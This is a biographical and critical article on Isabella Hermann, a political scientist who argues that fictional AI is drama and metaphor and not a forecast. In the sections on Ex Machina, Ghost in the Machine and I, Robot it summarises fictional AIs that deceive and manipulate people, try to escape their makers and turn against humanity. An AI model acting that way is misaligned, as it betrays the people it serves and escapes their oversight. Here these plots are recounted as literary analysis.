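# Isabella Hermann, political scientist of science fiction and artificial intelligence

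## Education, posts and the route to science fiction

Isabella Hermann is a German political scientist who studies science fiction and how it affects public thinking about technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI). Her doctorate is in International Relations, the study of how states and other actors deal with one another. She later spent three years coordinating an expert group at a German academy of sciences, where she worked on AI governance, the laws, standards, institutions and policies that guide how people build and use AI. She is best known for arguing that robots and thinking machines in fiction are drama and metaphor, and that people who treat them as forecasts overlook what governments and companies already do with AI. Her two later books, an introduction to science fiction and a study of hopeful stories about the future, cover much more than AI.

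The dates below come from *Isabella Hermann*, Hermann's own entry in the Speakerinnen directory of women speakers, except for the last row, which comes from the Weizenbaum Institute's page *Dr. Isabella Hermann*. The directory entry does not name the foundation or the advisory firm.

| Years | Study or post |
|---|---|
| 2004–2008 | Political science, Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU) Munich |
| 2009–2014 | Doctorate in International Relations, Goethe University Frankfurt |
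| 2015–2017 | Desk officer at a political foundation |
| 2017/2018 | Consultant at a political advisory firm |
| 2018–2021 | Coordinator of the working group on responsibility, machine learning and AI, Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities |
| 2021 | Programme director, Present Futures Forum, Technical University (TU) of Berlin |
| Since 2022 | Board member, Stiftung Zukunft Berlin, a Berlin foundation |
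| March 2026 – September 2027 | Associate researcher, Weizenbaum Institute |

### The thesis on respect

Reinhard Wolf, a professor at Frankfurt, argued in *Respect and disrespect in international politics* (2011) that governments may care whether others treat them as their own sense of importance demands, as well as about their material interests and the norms they think fit their identity. Scholars of International Relations usually explain what governments do by those interests or norms. Wolf's research programme, outlined in Goethe University Frankfurt's *Respect and Disrespect in International Relations*, expects respect to make a state readier to cooperate and disrespect to breed antagonism. Hermann wrote her doctoral thesis on the same subject at the same university, as a case study of one relationship.

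Hermann's case was the quarrel between the United States and Venezuela under Hugo Chávez, the left-wing president who called his programme the Bolivarian Revolution. She wanted to know why relations kept worsening and why Chávez's language about Washington grew more extreme than any obvious interest required. *Disrespect in the Current US-Venezuelan Relationship*, a conference abstract from the period of the research, proposes that the confrontational policy and rhetoric were retaliation, a way for Chávez's government to make up for feeling disrespected by the United States.

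Hermann spent six months in Caracas interviewing officials and academic analysts, who agreed with this. Their agreement proves little by itself, since officials of an aggrieved government have every reason to say it was wronged, and Hermann concedes in the abstract that the idea still needed a proper research design. She turned to discourse analysis, the close study of how speakers use language to portray themselves and others. It showed that the two governments disagreed about Venezuela's status. But this disagreement alone could not explain why Venezuelan foreign policy became radical only after the attempted coup of 2002, which in Hermann's account the United States indirectly supported. Part of the change was ordinary strategy, as Venezuela looked for allies against American influence. Strategy did not explain the insults, which Hermann argues served to show that the Chávez project had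 survived, was growing stronger and could not be toppled by a coup.

In this argument, wounded status accounts for whatever interest cannot explain. But other factors could account for it too, and an obvious one is that abuse of Washington won Chávez support at home. The title of the finished thesis is more careful than the abstract. It claims that status disagreement and disrespect "made the deterioration of US-Venezuelan-Relations possible", which makes them a condition for the deterioration but not necessarily its cause.

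The library catalogue lists the thesis, *The relevance of respect in international relations* (2014), under the double name Hermann-Hoffmann. The record for the online edition gives 2014 as the year of publication but 2025 as the year of the dissertation, without explanation. The later year may only mark the online release, since the record dates from 30 September 2025 and a print edition also exists. It can hardly be the year of the degree, because biographical notes from 2018 onwards already mention the doctorate.

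In a later article in the *St Antony's International Review*, *A Question of Status Misperceptions*, Hermann (2015) traced the deterioration to Chávez's election and to a fundamental disagreement between the two countries over Venezuelan identity. The election came before the abstract's turning point of 2002, but the two accounts are compatible if the election started the disagreement and the coup attempt made it more bitter.

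### Science fiction as a subject for International Relations

When Hermann began to publish on science fiction, scholars of International Relations had been writing about it for more than a decade. Iver Neumann examined diplomacy in *Star Trek* in 2001, and Jutta Weldes edited a volume on science fiction and world politics in 2003. Scholars were especially interested in *Battlestar Galactica*, a 2004–2009 television series about the survivors of a war with the Cylons, artificial beings some of whom look exactly like humans. By 2013, an entire volume on the series had appeared. The political scientist Stephen Dyson discussed it alongside *Star Trek* in a 2015 book, and in UConn Today he describes *Star Trek* as a product of the Cold War.

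These scholars disagreed about what such stories are good for. Fey, Poppe and Rauch, in *The Nuclear Taboo, Battlestar Galactica, and the Real World*, compare the series with the real world. Its characters use nuclear weapons often and sometimes massively, so one can ask what their world lacks that has kept real states from doing the same since the norm against nuclear use took hold. Patrick Thaddeus Jackson, interviewed in American University's *A Professor's Guide to the Galaxy*, uses the term "externalist" for explaining a film or series by the context it came from. He adds that scholars can also learn from how a novelist or film-maker struggles with the questions scholars study. Weldes went furthest. BMLV (2011), the Austrian defence ministry's paper on *Star Trek* and missions abroad, summarises her view: people know the real world, like fiction, only through language, images and ideas,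 and fiction is a powerful part of that reality. On this view, science fiction is part of the conduct of world politics as well as a depiction of it. The same paper notes that critics of Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme called it "Star Wars" to make it sound like fantasy.

Hermann's first contribution to this literature was closer to the externalist approach. In *Boundaries and Otherness in Science Fiction*, Hermann (2018) treats science fiction as a mirror of the society that makes it and examines what four films show about borders. She calls her subject "boundary management", the way stories deal with places where material, social, ethical or ideological borders overlap. She draws on the social psychologist Henri Tajfel, whose work suggests that a group needs an outsider, or Other, to define itself against. The Other may be an enemy, like the invaders who unite mankind in *Independence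 Day*, or a rival worth imitating, like the peaceable Vulcans of *Star Trek*. Hermann argues that people cannot escape their border conflicts, but carry them into any future they imagine and draw new borders there.

In *Equilibrium* (2002), a dictatorship that arose after a third world war makes everyone take a drug against emotion, on the theory that feelings cause wars. Hermann replies that good decisions need emotion as much as bad ones do, and that strong institutions keep the peace. In *Code 46* (2003), a world authority has replaced the system of states. It uses people's genes instead of passports to control where they may travel, and also to decide with whom they may have children. A poor population is shut out of the great cities.

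In *Children of Men* (2006), by contrast, nobody has borne a child for almost twenty years, international cooperation has collapsed, and Britain, apparently the last state that more or less works, concentrates on keeping migrants out. Hermann connects this with Kenneth Waltz's neorealism, the theory that states must look after themselves because there is no authority above them, and that cooperation between them is only ever temporary. In the fourth film, *District 9* (2009), a spaceship full of sick and frightened aliens stops over Johannesburg, and humans put them in a camp policed by a private company. Hermann is most interested in a point the film never mentions, that the aliens' arrival changes nothing outside South Africa, although the theorist Alexander Wendt had suggested that such a meeting might give humanity a common identity.

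These readings of the four films are persuasive, but they are weaker as support for a claim about the human condition. Hermann chose films that deal openly with politics. She says this protects against over-interpretation, but it also means the films were bound to contain what she was looking for. All four are dystopias, which have borders and outcasts almost by definition. She also sets aside camera, sound and special effects to concentrate on plot. The article does establish a more modest claim, that film-makers after 2000 used invented worlds to argue about surveillance, migration and exclusion.

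The article ends with a second claim that is slightly at odds with the first. Hermann writes that science fiction, besides reflecting the present, lets people play through problems that may arise, and so can help policymakers prepare for them.

Hermann has explained only briefly how she moved from work on Venezuela to work on the Cylons. According to the contributor's note at the end of the 2018 article, a long-standing fascination with the social and political impact of new technologies led her to give talks and publish on science fiction and global politics. She then took the post at the Academy, according to the note, because the smart machines of science fiction were becoming real, along with the ethical worries about them. By this account, she turned to science fiction before she worked professionally on AI. A shorter festival biography from the same years, Babylon Berlin's *Panel Discussion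 with Isabella Hermann*, describes her as a political scientist by training and a science-fiction fan by passion.

Neither note links Hermann's work on science fiction to the thesis on respect, but the texts overlap. Both are about how a group sees itself in relation to another, and both borrow from social psychology. The pages on *Equilibrium* also contain the criticism that International Relations long treated emotion as a mere departure from rationality, which would be natural for a student of disrespect to make. The two may belong to one line of thought, but this is an inference from the texts, and Hermann has not claimed it. Even less is known about the role of the years at the foundation and the advisory firm. They fall between the thesis and the first known work on science fiction, but the dates alone don't show what they contributed.

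### The Academy's working group

The Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities (BBAW) runs interdisciplinary working groups for limited terms. Its council set up the group "Responsibility: Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence" on 30 November 2017, and work began the following year. On the group's page, BBAW asks who is responsible if an AI system disadvantages or injures somebody, whether the people who chose the data, those who programmed the algorithm, or those who failed to watch over the system. It also asks whether existing ideas of responsibility still suffice.

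Christoph Markschies, the Academy's president by the time the group finished, led the group as speaker, with Jens Krause as deputy. Hermann was its scientific coordinator. Some later biographies, among them Rise of AI's *Dr. Isabella Hermann*, describe her as "steering" the group, which fairly describes the daily work but could mislead readers about who was in charge. Hermann also contributed to the group's publication series. She is the first of five authors on its opening issue, *Vertrauenswürdige KI?* (Hermann, Kolliarakis and colleagues, 2020), whose title pairs trustworthy AI with a call for forward-looking policy. She edited the closing issue with Ute Tintemann and wrote one of its sections with Günter Stock, a former president of the Academy.

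That closing issue, Ammon, Dössel and colleagues (2021), *Verantwortungsvoller Einsatz von KI?*, describes the work. The members, who included engineers, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, first discussed whether an AI system could itself be trustworthy or responsible. They soon dropped the question as unproductive, reasoning that responsibility requires a rational subject and only people qualify. They then asked which people are responsible for which step. To find out what firms were doing, they held structured interviews with representatives of Amazon, the insurer Allianz, Bosch, Deloitte, the consultancy Kienbaum and two companies, Precire and 100 Worte, that assess personality from language for personnel departments. With the German Council on Foreign Relations, they ran a two-day workshop on European AI governance, where researchers and company representatives met officials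 from German ministries, experts on technical standards and members of the European Commission's expert group on AI.

The members signed the recommendations jointly but took individual responsibility for the chapters behind them. Their main point was that people need the competence to judge a system's predictions and, as far as possible, check them before anyone acts on them. Developers should therefore design systems whose results users can follow, and legislators should regulate, sector by sector, systems that do not allow this. Professional users need training, and everyone else needs to be taught the basics. Hermann chaired the event at which the group presented this work on 26 April 2021, according to BBAW's *Wie kann ein verantwortungsvoller Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz gelingen?* (2021).

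In the foreword, Hermann, Markschies and Krause wrote that the company interviews had shown what the technology could really do, and that the public often badly overrates it and arrives at exaggerated scenarios of threat. Hermann had by then been saying something similar about films for more than two years. In December 2018, in the first year of the coordinating post, the Berlin internet research institute HIIG published her essay *Terminator wird uns nicht retten* ("Terminator will not save us"), which argues that people unfortunately cannot learn to handle AI from science-fiction films. The article of the same year, which looked at borders, had recommended science fiction to policymakers as a rehearsal for the future, but Hermann now thought that this kind of rehearsal did harm when the subject was AI.

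### After the Academy

Hermann's post at the Present Futures Forum followed in 2021. The forum had a page on the website of TU Berlin's philosophers of technology, and a TU Berlin colloquium listing still links to it. According to Speakerinnen, Hermann also conceived and curated a two-day online congress that year for five Eastern European branches of the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, to mark the centenary of the Polish science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem.

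Since then Hermann has worked largely as an independent analyst and speaker. For the schoolbook publisher Westermann she gave three talks on what education could learn from science fiction and led a workshop for teachers on using it in class. International Relations is still one of her fields of research, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, where she now studies desirable digital futures in science-fiction literature. Her page at the Brussels think tank Bruegel lists a June 2023 podcast that discusses a handbook of global politics in the twenty-second century and how scholars write about a future they cannot observe.

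## What Hermann argues about artificial intelligence in fiction

Hermann made her case most fully in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, an article published online in the journal *AI & Society* in October 2021, some months after the Academy's working group had presented its results. She thinks films about intelligent machines are a poor guide to real ones, and bases her explanation on the purpose of the films. Recent events had made it easy to believe that reality was catching up with the cinema. AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Saudi Arabia had given citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia in 2017, and Angela Merkel had met Sophia for a public conversation in 2018. Hermann (2021) argues that Sophia follows a script and that AlphaGo, though complex, has no interests or feelings of its own.

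### Forecast or drama

Many scholars approach such films as AI narratives, meaning stories about intelligent machines, in fiction or elsewhere, which they study for their effect on developers, the public and policymakers. According to the overview in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, which lists Hermann among the earlier contributors, this research has paid particular attention to public perceptions. Hermann does not deny that stories have such effects, but she objects to treating the machine in a story as a serious picture of what real AI may become, and thus the film as a forecast. "Science-fictional AI", her term for AI as it appears in science fiction, robots included, serves human dramas for a human audience. She reverses the usual explanation, arguing that writers invent the particular kinds of AI their dramatic stories need.

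She supports this with two concepts from literary theory. One is the "novum", Darko Suvin's term for the invented but scientifically explainable novelty from which a science-fiction story starts. The explanation only has to hold inside the story. A faster-than-light spaceship qualifies if the story treats it as a product of engineering, but this doesn't mean that engineers are close to building one. Hermann thinks the same is true of robots. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, quotes her account of the novum at length and agrees that AI in science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments but not valid foresight.

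The other concept is the mega-text, the stock of images, themes and references that has built up across all science fiction and that experienced readers recognise. The critic Damien Broderick calls such readers "native speakers". When robots revolt on screen, a native speaker thinks of earlier revolts and what they stood for, while other viewers may see only machines attacking people.

Hermann writes that in most popular films about AI, either a machine with a body tries to become more human or a computer system tries to rule humanity. Audiences pity or love a robot more easily if it moves, speaks and suffers like a person, so human actors usually play it. The director Willi Kubica told a Berlin panel in 2019 that an AI that learns and adapts is perfect for a story, because a character should always learn something. The ruling computer has to be almighty because people expect war and destruction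 on a grand scale from a blockbuster. Both kinds of film give the machine the abilities the plot requires, which go far beyond what engineers could build.

These machines can also be metaphors. Those with bodies often represent people whom others refuse to treat as fully human, such as slaves, servants and outsiders. Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, stands for what it means to be an equal among humans. Ruling systems such as Skynet in the *Terminator* films represent the helplessness of an individual under a dictatorship. Hermann borrows Steven Shorrock's comparison of HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to an organisation that cannot admit its flaws and blames its failures on "human error".

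Hermann limits her argument to mainstream films and series and lists some exceptions, among them the digital pets in Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*. But Chiang's story is also a drama, which suggests that blockbusters depend on human-like or almighty machines while drama in general does not. A claim about blockbusters may be enough for her purpose, since their machines are the ones people know. When the German Informatics Society asked Germans in 2019 to name the best-known fictional AIs, the Terminator, R2-D2 and the talking car KITT were among the top answers.

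### The people behind the system

Hermann objects that asking what a film robot wants, as people do when they take it for a forecast, leaves out the people who built it and use it. She relies on Johnson and Verdicchio, for whom an AI system includes everyone who researches it, sets up the institutions around it, monitors it, maintains it or intervenes in it. Their term "sociotechnical blindness" means overlooking the people and institutions that make an AI system what it is. Someone who does this can easily believe that the system came about by itself, and may then expect it to develop its own plans.

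Hermann gives priority to the risks that come from people using AI against other people. Governments and companies use it to score people, nudge them (steer their behaviour without giving orders), discriminate against them, exploit them and watch them. One of her examples is an internal recruiting tool at Amazon, which learned from past data to treat men as the best candidates for technical jobs. The tool reproduced a pattern in data that people had chosen.

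As part of this argument, Hermann states flatly that machines do not have intentions. This is a claim about real systems, and analyzing films cannot establish it. If it were wrong, her explanation of why films portray machines as they do would still hold, but her ranking of the risks might not.

### *Ex Machina*

Hermann tests the argument on three popular films that scholars of AI narratives had already analysed. She writes most about Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2015). Nathan, who runs Bluebook, a company like Google or Facebook, has secretly built a humanoid robot named Ava at his laboratory in the wilderness. He trained Ava on the data Bluebook collects about how people interact. He then brings in Caleb, a shy employee, for a "reversed Turing test". In Alan Turing's original test, a judge has to tell a hidden machine from a person, whereas Caleb can see that Ava is a machine and has to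 decide how human she seems. Ava makes him fall in love with her, fools both men and escapes.

The film works only if viewers, like Caleb, understand that Ava is a robot and then make the mistake of forgetting it. The film-makers therefore avoided the metal of the robot in *Metropolis* and the gold of C-3PO in *Star Wars*, and made Ava sleek, attractive and vulnerable. A human actress plays her, with visual effects to make the mechanical parts look plausible. Hermann points out that these choices served the plot and were not meant as a model for engineers.

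A viewer who takes the film literally could conclude that a machine trained on enough human behaviour may become conscious and learn to manipulate people for its own ends. Hermann finds the training method quite plausible and accepts that a system trained on social data might manipulate people. But in her view the danger comes from unseen software that manipulates people to serve others' political and commercial interests. Murray Shanahan, the professor of cognitive robotics who advised Garland, praised the film because viewers could spend the rest of the evening arguing about whether Ava is conscious. Hermann considers such arguments interesting philosophy but says they do nothing to show where the risks are.

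She also objects to the film's picture of science. Nobody explains how Ava's brain works or why her face and movements look natural, and one man working alone could hardly have built her. Nathan is closer to an alchemist than a scientist, and he is one of many fictional creators who lose control of what they make. Isaac Asimov called the fear behind such stories the "Frankenstein complex".

Hermann argues that the film is about irresponsible science and, above all, men and women. Nathan represents the male ego of the technology industry, and Ava belongs to an old tradition, going back to Pygmalion and his statue, of women whom men design for their own pleasure. Angela Watercutter complained in *Wired* that the only female lead exists to arouse the male lead and can get what she wants only as a femme fatale. Kyle Buchanan defended the film in *Vulture* because Ava is born into a system that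 measures her worth by how men respond to her. Hermann does not side with either critic, since both take the film's subject to be gender in the present.

Hermann concludes that neither *Ex Machina* nor *Her*, a film about a man and his operating system, addresses the pressing challenges around the future of AI. One of her own examples seems to conflict with this. She notes that companies give digital assistants such as Alexa and Siri female voices and characters to suit the expectations of developers and users, which is sexism in the design of a real product. A viewer who reads Ava as a metaphor could arrive directly at this problem. Metaphorical readings may therefore lead viewers back to real AI more often than she allows, though to the people who make it rather than to what it supposedly wants.

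### Robot rights and Asimov's laws

Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* (2001) is about David, a robot boy who feels and needs love. A couple take him in while their own son is in a coma and abandon him when the son recovers. David spends the rest of the film looking for the Blue Fairy from *Pinocchio*, hoping to win back his human mother. Seo-Young Chu reads the film as preparing the way for robot rights. Hermann agrees that viewers are supposed to pity David, who is played by a real child, but thinks that concern for the suffering of robots distracts from the rights and welfare of people. She finds it absurd that the robot Sophia can seem to have more rights in Saudi Arabia than Saudi women. Her other example is clickworkers, mostly in the Global South, who label data for AI systems or moderate violent material for social platforms. Their work is often precarious and harmful to their mental health.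 She also observes that entrepreneurs and developers choose to build machines that look human to reach economic or other goals.

Hermann reads the robots of *A.I.*, which humans torture for entertainment in an arena, as symbols of all the cruelty that people commit against one another. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, also rejects the literal reading but thinks the film is about a corporation that keeps selling the fairy tale of living machines while rising seas flood the cities. Although they interpret the film differently, they agree on what it does not predict, and only that agreement matters for Hermann's warning about AI.

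*I, Robot* (2004) is set in 2035, when robots serve people in every part of life. VIKI, the robot manufacturer's central computer, decides that people cannot be trusted with their own survival because they wage wars and poison the Earth. It turns a new series of robots against humanity and is prepared to sacrifice some people for the rest. Its reasoning goes back to Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human being or let one come to harm, require it to obey orders, and let it protect itself only where the other rules permit. VIKI reinterprets a later "zeroth" law, which puts humanity as a whole first.

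People who want to build ethical machines sometimes discuss Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as a starting point. Hermann replies that Asimov invented the laws to produce good plots, and that they do so because they fail. She accepts that VIKI, the artificial intelligence in the film *I, Robot*, can be read as a criticism of utilitarian thinking that ignores the individual, and the film's robot servants as a picture of slavery and inequality. For practical purposes, she agrees with the analyst P. W. Singer, who wrote that the bigger question is the ethics of the people behind the machines.

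### Film clichés in science communication

Hermann accepts that a novelist may use a conscious robot as a metaphor, but not that science communication may do the same, because its job is to inform people about facts. A viewer who does not know science fiction's mega-text may take away only the cliché that AI is conscious and acts on its own. She gives two examples that their makers presented as informing the public.

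*Ghost in the Machine* (2019), a short documentary by two Cambridge research institutes, is about whether machines could become conscious. Interviews with researchers alternate with a fictional story in which a laboratory tests an AI for consciousness, emotions and the will to survive. The AI, played by a child, tries to trick the lead researcher into letting it out. Hermann suspects that the story was modelled on *Ex Machina*. She argues that *Ex Machina*, as a drama, needed an actress to play its AI, Ava, but that in a film about science, portraying AI as a child with a mind of its own only hides the fact that people make AI systems.

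Hermann objects that the short drama *The Intelligence Explosion* (2017) presents AI as beyond human control. The Guardian published the drama, which is about how to stop a robot from becoming evil, in a series on the science of daily life. A company representative, a programmer and an ethicist debate whether they can give an AI called Günther ethical safeguards. Meanwhile Günther, played by a human actor, becomes superintelligent and ascends to a higher form of existence, much as the operating system does in *Her*.

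Hermann's claim that the two films reinforce clichés is a plausible guess, since she offers no evidence of what audiences learned from either. Her complaint that they neglect present-day applications is a little unfair to *Ghost in the Machine*, which set out to discuss consciousness. Her point about casting is stronger, because a child's face suggests that the machine is conscious before any of the experts has spoken.

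### Who has to act

Hermann's conclusion about governance follows from her view that AI systems serve human purposes. She expects AI to improve health, farming, infrastructure and environmental protection. But people have to decide what counts as an improvement, and Hermann calls this a social negotiation over goals that no technical solution can replace. People also choose and collect the data, which carry old injustices. Since the design, development and use of technology are never neutral, she argues, people have to guide them through ethics, norms, standards and regulation. She proposes no particular law in the article, and the Academy group's sector-by-sector recommendations were more concrete.

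Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, two leading scholars of AI narratives, want stories about intelligent machines to reflect broadly what the technology can do. Hermann accepts this for science communication but not for fiction. She argues that demanding technical accuracy would impoverish the genre's metaphors, restrict artistic freedom and make novelists and film-makers responsible for getting AI right, a duty she assigns to politicians, scientists and science communicators. Like Suvin, she considers forecasting a legitimate secondary use of science fiction that becomes dangerous when people forget it is secondary.

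### How the argument developed

Hermann had already made most of these arguments in her essay of December 2018. Its English version, HIIG's *Terminator won't save us* (2018), begins with the programmer Aya Jaff, who writes software to optimise very specific tasks and finds that people imagine her building Hollywood robots. The essay's main example of a real danger is predictive policing in the United States. Police there use past crime data to decide whom to watch, and because those records marked African Americans as a criminal group, police watch mostly them. Hermann calls for diverse teams of programmers, an informed public, bold policy and smart regulation. She also wants a "positive narrative" about the future, so that people make use of what AI offers.

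In 2020 she returned to the subject in an article whose title places AI in science fiction between magic and technology. The editorial in FIfF-Kommunikation (2020), the magazine of a German association of socially engaged computer professionals, quotes the article's conclusion, which repeats the earlier demands almost word for word and adds measures for justice and equal opportunity. The *AI & Society* article a year later does not include the call for a positive narrative. That call never fit well with the rest of her argument, because she wanted stories to change how people feel about real AI while arguing that people should not take their view of AI from stories. Hermann could answer that a political vision differs from a film plot, but she does not make this distinction in either text.

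The 2021 article contrasts literal and metaphorical readings. Later that year, in the same magazine, Hermann treated them as the two ends of a scale. *Die Doppelblind-Mission* (Hermann and Turtschi, 2021) combines a story by the science-fiction author Tom Turtschi with commentary by Hermann. In the story, a soldier steers an armed drone through a foggy valley, killing monsters for points. Afterwards, her commander tells her that neither soldiers nor staff are allowed to know whether a mission is real or simulated. In the last part, a blind girl who finds her way by echo witnesses the drone's mechanical spiders killing her people.

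Hermann places the opening near the realistic end of the scale, because drones, swarms and virtual reality exist, and the secret about the missions in the middle, as a distorted picture of the present. She puts the massacre near the metaphorical end, because propaganda and wars over resources do not depend on AI, though AI makes them worse. The interpretation also depends a lot on the audience. One viewer may take *The Matrix*, in which machines have enslaved humanity, as a real warning against building intelligent machines, and another as an image of totalitarianism or colonialism. Hermann concedes a lot here, because she now treats a literal reading as one of several that a work permits. She also grants that science fiction can help professional forecasters whose methods have got stuck.

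By 2024, the people describing an AI takeover included scientists and company heads. *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* (Hermann, 2024) begins with Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about superintelligence, and Elon Musk's comparison of AI to summoning a demon. Hermann adds the 2023 open statement on the risk of extinction, whose signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. She finds the plots of *Terminator* and *The Matrix* in these warnings, and also reads them as metaphors for systems of rule that nobody can oppose. She points out that an AI called Indra replaces Aldous Huxley's human rulers in the 2020 television version of *Brave New World*.

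The essay leaves open whether the warnings are more than marketing and a distraction from privacy, copyright and working conditions, though Hermann borrows Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for people who warn against unrestrained AI while building it without restraint. This fits Altman and Hassabis, but not Hawking or Bostrom, who were not running AI companies. A larger difficulty is that a warning can resemble a film without being false. A film-maker can use a robot as a metaphor, but Hawking and Bostrom meant their warnings literally.

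Heffernan, who cites Hermann on literal readings, had gone further the year before, concluding that the fear of superintelligent machines comes from fiction rather than science. She traces it to Turing, who wrote in 1951 that machines would probably take control as they do in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). The novel is a satire whose characters destroy 271 years' worth of inventions after a long quarrel over a laundry mangle. But Turing also argued that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another, and these reasons do not depend on Butler's novel.

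The 2024 essay is more original where Hermann turns to universities. She takes up the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson's remark that science itself is the artificial intelligence people fear, since it is collective, abstract and mechanical. If so, universities should not use AI merely to speed up bad procedures. A grading program might mark down a well-argued essay because a student from a less privileged home used plain words. Hermann would rather use AI to detect such bias in human marking, and she wants teachers to discuss tools like ChatGPT openly instead of banning them.

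Mehnert, Hermann and colleagues return to the scale in *Exploring technologies through imaginary worlds*, a July 2026 journal introduction on science fiction and technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely consequences for society. They write that realistic readings can give assessors a view they often lack of how a technology fits into people's lives. They describe science fiction as a narrative form of technology assessment. This is much more favorable to forecasting than the 2021 article, but the introduction has five authors, so it is impossible to say how much of the change is Hermann's. They also repeat her warning that literal readings of AI in fiction obscure biased algorithms and surveillance.

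## Books and current research on hopeful futures

When the *AI & Society* article came out in October 2021, Hermann was about to open an event on a different subject, what fiction can offer people who expect the future to be bad. Her answer is the anti-dystopia, a category she uses for stories that start from present crises and recover hope and the ability to act, without promising a perfect society. She has since written a book about anti-dystopias, and the concept led to her current research on digital technology.

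### The Anti-Dystopian Congress

The Goethe-Instituts in Bratislava, Budapest, Krakow, Prague and Riga organised the Anti-Dystopian Congress, the online event for Lem's centenary. According to Goethe-Institut (2021), it ran for three days, from 10 to 12 November, though Hermann's directory entry lists two. Up to 200 people could take part on a video platform with virtual rooms.

The programme's thesis was that dystopias can warn people but offer only criticism, and so leave them resigned. The great political utopias lost their appeal when communism failed and neoliberalism did not deliver what it had promised. The organisers proposed to stop looking for a perfect society and instead resist the bad ones. The future would be "imperfect and chaotic", but people could still improve it.

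The science-fiction author Cory Doctorow gave the opening keynote, in conversation with Hermann. The keynote's announcement in Goethe-Institut's full programme defines a dystopia as a society whose members are helpless to fix things when they go wrong. This is more precise than the congress's own thesis because it identifies the evil as helplessness rather than disaster, and Hermann's later definition relies on the same distinction. Several panels dealt with AI and technology. One followed a Czech play written with the help of an AI system and discussed how far such systems can imitate human creativity. Another started from Lem's stories and compared speculative fiction's treatment of AI with religious narratives. A third asked whether speculative fiction could teach people to develop fair technologies, which was a hopeful question given that Hermann had warned a month earlier against taking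 fictional AI literally.

Hermann explained the reasoning in her essay for *Fantastikforschung als Hoffnungsforschung*, a forum on hope in fantastic fiction by Wiedergrün, Unterhuber and colleagues (2021). She lists AI, climate change, pandemics and surveillance among the present fears that dystopias exaggerate. She objects that comfortable viewers get rid of their fear in the cinema and change nothing, while many people, above all in the Global South, already live in the conditions on the screen. Utopias have another weakness. Lem said in 1992 that perfect happiness was no subject for literature, because literature cannot develop without conflict.

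Her main example is the climate. Hermann thought it very unlikely that emissions would fall fast enough to limit warming to 1.5 or 2 degrees. She thought people should still try to cut them, but should also make sure that missing the target does not leave everyone fighting for survival. She followed the novelist Jonathan Franzen, who argued that democracy, the rule of law and a humane immigration policy become more urgent as the climate gets worse. This political argument does not depend on fiction, but in her view novels add a picture of people living decently in a damaged world.

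### *Science-Fiction zur Einführung*

Hermann's first book on the genre, *Science-Fiction zur Einführung* (2023), is a 208-page introduction from the Hamburg publisher Junius. In *Zwischen Metapher und Möglichkeit* (2024), a review for the sociology site Soziopolis, the literary scholar Niels Penke explains that Hermann defines science fiction by its double meaning. A story imagines a possible future and is also a metaphor for the present. She takes this idea from Kim Stanley Robinson, who compares the genre to a three-dimensional image. Viewers of *Blade Runner*, for instance, learn more about the years in which it was made than about the future.

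Hermann opens the book with what readers can do with science fiction, then devotes three long chapters to robots and AI, the conquest of space, and climate change and environmental disaster. The book is not a history of the genre. She treats science fiction as a magnifying glass for such problems and does not expect it to supply quick solutions. When discussing gender, she returns to the tradition of artificial women behind *Ex Machina*. She also doubts technical fixes and looks to cooperation and flatter hierarchies for a better life.

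Penke likes the book. He thinks good introductions to popular genres are rare, and he credits Hermann with training readers to see through nonsense while making them want to read and watch more. He complains mildly that a book that jumps between periods needs an index of names. His larger objection is to the scale between literal and metaphorical readings, on which Hermann had already placed Turtschi's drone story. She calls it a continuum in the book, but Penke objects that her descriptions are mostly either-or, leaving two poles with little between them. He would prefer a scale from a technical to a social perspective, and would ask who benefits from a technology and who bears its burdens.

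The drone story is a reasonable reply to the first point, since Hermann put its three scenes at three different places on the scale, which an either-or choice would not allow. Penke's alternative is also appealing, because Hermann wants people to ask who benefits from real AI and who loses, and her scale does not measure that.

### *Zukunft ohne Angst*

Hermann's *Zukunft ohne Angst* ("Future without fear"), which the Munich publisher oekom released in 2025, is a short book for general readers. She begins with word counts. German newspapers used "Dystopie" four times a year 25 years ago and more than 500 times recently. They used the adjective once in 1998 and over 700 times in 2023. Hermann notices that journalists now apply the word to the real world. A 2023 newspaper article, for example, describes heat records and the polling of the far-right AfD as a dystopia without mentioning any novel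 or film. The figures are therefore better evidence of a mood among journalists than of a large increase in dystopian stories.

She is more cautious than she was in 2021 about saying that dystopias do harm. She cites a study suggesting that *The Hunger Games* could make young people more open to radical political action, and a British survey in which people who had just seen the climate film *The Day After Tomorrow* were more worried and more willing to act, at least for a while. But she also cites research on environmental education, which found that frightening lessons can paralyse people, and many critics' worry that a mass of dystopias becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. She adds that dystopian stories often end with a hero or a new machine saving everyone, so writers don't have to show how people live afterwards.

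Hermann argues that an elite usually wants to impose utopia, that it turns totalitarian when its rulers disregard individuals, and that it shuts out whoever does not fit. She points out that the societies in *Brave New World*, *1984* and Dave Eggers's *The Circle*, a novel about an all-seeing internet company, are utopias to their rulers and that only the dissenters find them dystopian.

The literary scholar Tom Moylan had already called utopias that admit their faults "critical utopias". Hermann's examples include Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed*. She objects that these novels begin when the better society already exists. Readers who feel they have lost control of events want to know how to reach one from a bad start, and she thinks anti-dystopias address this.

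She gives the category three features. First, the story begins in the catastrophes of the Anthropocene, the age in which human activity shapes the whole Earth. Second, it separates catastrophe from dystopia, so a disaster does not have to end in tyranny or a war of all against all. Third, it stays imperfect, because people keep struggling for improvement and never reach a final state. Futures Garden's *Anti-Dystopia*, a reader's notes on the book, lists justice, community and change as the values that make the second feature possible. Community includes a share in decisions, and change means accepting that transformation is constant and trying to shape it.

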